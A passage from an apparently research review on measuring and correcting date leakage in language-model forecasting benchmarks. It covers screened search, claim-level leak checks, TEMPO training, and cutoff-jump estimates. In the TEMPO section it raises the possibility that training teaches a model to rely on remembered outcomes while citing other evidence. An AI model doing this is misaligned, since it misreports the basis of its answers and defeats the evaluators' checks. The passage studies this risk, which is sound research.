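Developers who didn't save the evidence at the time have to reconstruct it, and each method has gaps. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, fails when an agent follows a link to a page that nobody saved, and limits how fast agents can read its pages. *CruxBench* (2026) uses a news archive with publication times, which leaves out evidence that never appeared as a news article. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of long engineering tasks, gives agents a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, but notes that this doesn't control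 what models already know or how the search ranks pages.

Another approach lets models search the live web but screens what they find. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* uses a language model to remove content that dates from after the cutoff or reveals the answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combine screened live search with an offline archive. In their tests, search improved all eight models, and the best three scored slightly better than the market on 54 Polymarket questions. Good forecasting would produce these results, but so would a few leaks that the screen missed.

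Screening can bias a test even when it catches every leak. Suppose an article first predicted that a merger would fail, and its editors later added that the merger had gone through. The screen removes the article, so the system never sees the misleading prediction it would have read at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes the system look better than it is.

### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

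A grader who can't keep leaks out can look for them in the model's explanation of its forecast. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into single factual claims and search for the earliest date each claim was public. A claim counts as a leak if that date is later than the forecast date.

One measure of leakage weights each of the model's claims by its effect on the prediction. Researchers show the model different combinations of its claims and measure how much each claim changes the forecast on average. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total effect. If three claims have effects of 30, 15 and 5 points and only the 15-point claim leaks, the rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%.

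They tested three models on 1,942 old questions, which had settled before the models' cutoffs, and on 827 new ones, which settled after them.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions, told to respect the date | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Old questions, date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Old questions, search and claim checks | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
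| New questions, told to respect the date | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| New questions, date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| New questions, search and claim checks | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

On new questions without search, the rate is close to zero, as it should be, so the measure rarely raises false alarms. With search, the rate rises to about 17%. The increase must come from the pages the search returned, because the models can't have learned the outcomes in training. The last method, TimeSPEC, discards leaked claims, searches again and bases the forecast only on claims that pass the check.

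Removing visible leaks may not be enough, because a model's forecast can reflect an outcome that doesn't appear in its explanation. For example, a model trained on reports that a company's share price rose could forecast the rise and justify it with sound arguments that use only earlier information. Claude Sonnet 4's average Brier score on old questions was between 0.158 and 0.161 under all the methods, including those that removed nearly all visible leaks. The leaks may never have improved its forecasts, or the information that did may never have appeared in its explanations.

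### Training a model to respect the date

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model to avoid using later information, instead of checking its answers for leaks afterwards. The model answers each training question several times and lists its evidence with dates. It is rewarded for accuracy only if none of these answers cites evidence from after the cutoff. Otherwise, each answer is rewarded only for avoiding leaks, and earns 1 with no leaked claims, 0.61 with one and 0.37 with two.

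Researchers trained two Qwen models to rank shares, predict athletes' salaries and forecast court rulings. Leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Performance improved by 6–13% where the evidence available at the time was informative, and held steady where it wasn't.

Zhang and Stadie attribute these gains to better use of legitimate evidence, but the training could also have taught the model to use what it remembers and cite something else. The method relies on dates that the model states, adjusted by a program that checks whether they are plausible, and the training rewards correct answers about events the model may remember. Accuracy on questions that settled after training would help separate the two explanations, but the study has only 26 to 100 such questions per task.

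### Estimating the leak and correcting the score

A simpler check compares a model's scores on questions that settled before and after its cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier ones as a sign of possible leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows that this check can't be trusted. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could be in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff than about later months, so their forecasts get worse with time even without a leak. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* reaches a similar conclusion for trial forecasts, where a comparison of older and newer results seemed to rule out memorisation but couldn't.

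Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone cannot distinguish leakage from this genuine decline, however many questions there are. They propose two ways to supply the missing information.

One test for leakage checks whether a model's error jumps at its training cutoff. Error should rise gradually as the model's legitimate knowledge becomes outdated, but abruptly where its memory of outcomes ends. If its average Brier score is 0.15 on questions that settled just before the cutoff and 0.20 on those that settled just after, leakage improves its score by about 0.05 near that date.

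The other way to estimate leakage uses a second, "clean" model whose training ended too early for it to know any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's score worsens from 0.12 on questions from before its training cutoff to 0.19 on later ones, while the clean model's goes from 0.16 to 0.18. The clean model's change of 0.02 is the decline expected without leakage. The other 0.05 of the tested model's decline is attributed to leakage, which makes its corrected score for the earlier questions 0.17. This works only if the two models' knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. Using the old and much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model made the leakage in one test look larger.

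The method was tested with planted leaks. Two copies of a model were trained on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's news-style documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's did not. The copies scored about the same on questions with no such documents. On questions with 64 of them, the copy given the outcomes had a Brier score that was better by 0.063. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the average gain of 0.024 per affected question. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which taught the model to say no too often and worsened its later forecasts. A jump therefore shows that something leaked, but it can greatly overstate how much.

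The method found one clear sign of leakage in real models. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made live fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. However, the comparison had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and the drop was 0.034 and not statistically significant when the baseline was models from other developers. The test found no significant leakage in the other leading models, but in the main comparison it could reliably detect only leaks of at least 0.05 to 0.11, which is larger than most gaps between models near the top of a leaderboard.

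The method also assumes that a model works without search, because leaks through search continue past the training cutoff and so produce no jump there. The jump is smaller when outcomes become obvious before their questions officially settle, because a model can have learned the result of a question that settled after its cutoff.

For forecast paths, the method would need to estimate a separate correction at each lead time, because a single average would be too small for the early forecasts, where leaks help most, and too large for the late ones. The method also classifies each question by its settlement date, so it would treat the April forecast of the September event as free of leaks, even though the model had already learned the news from May and June.
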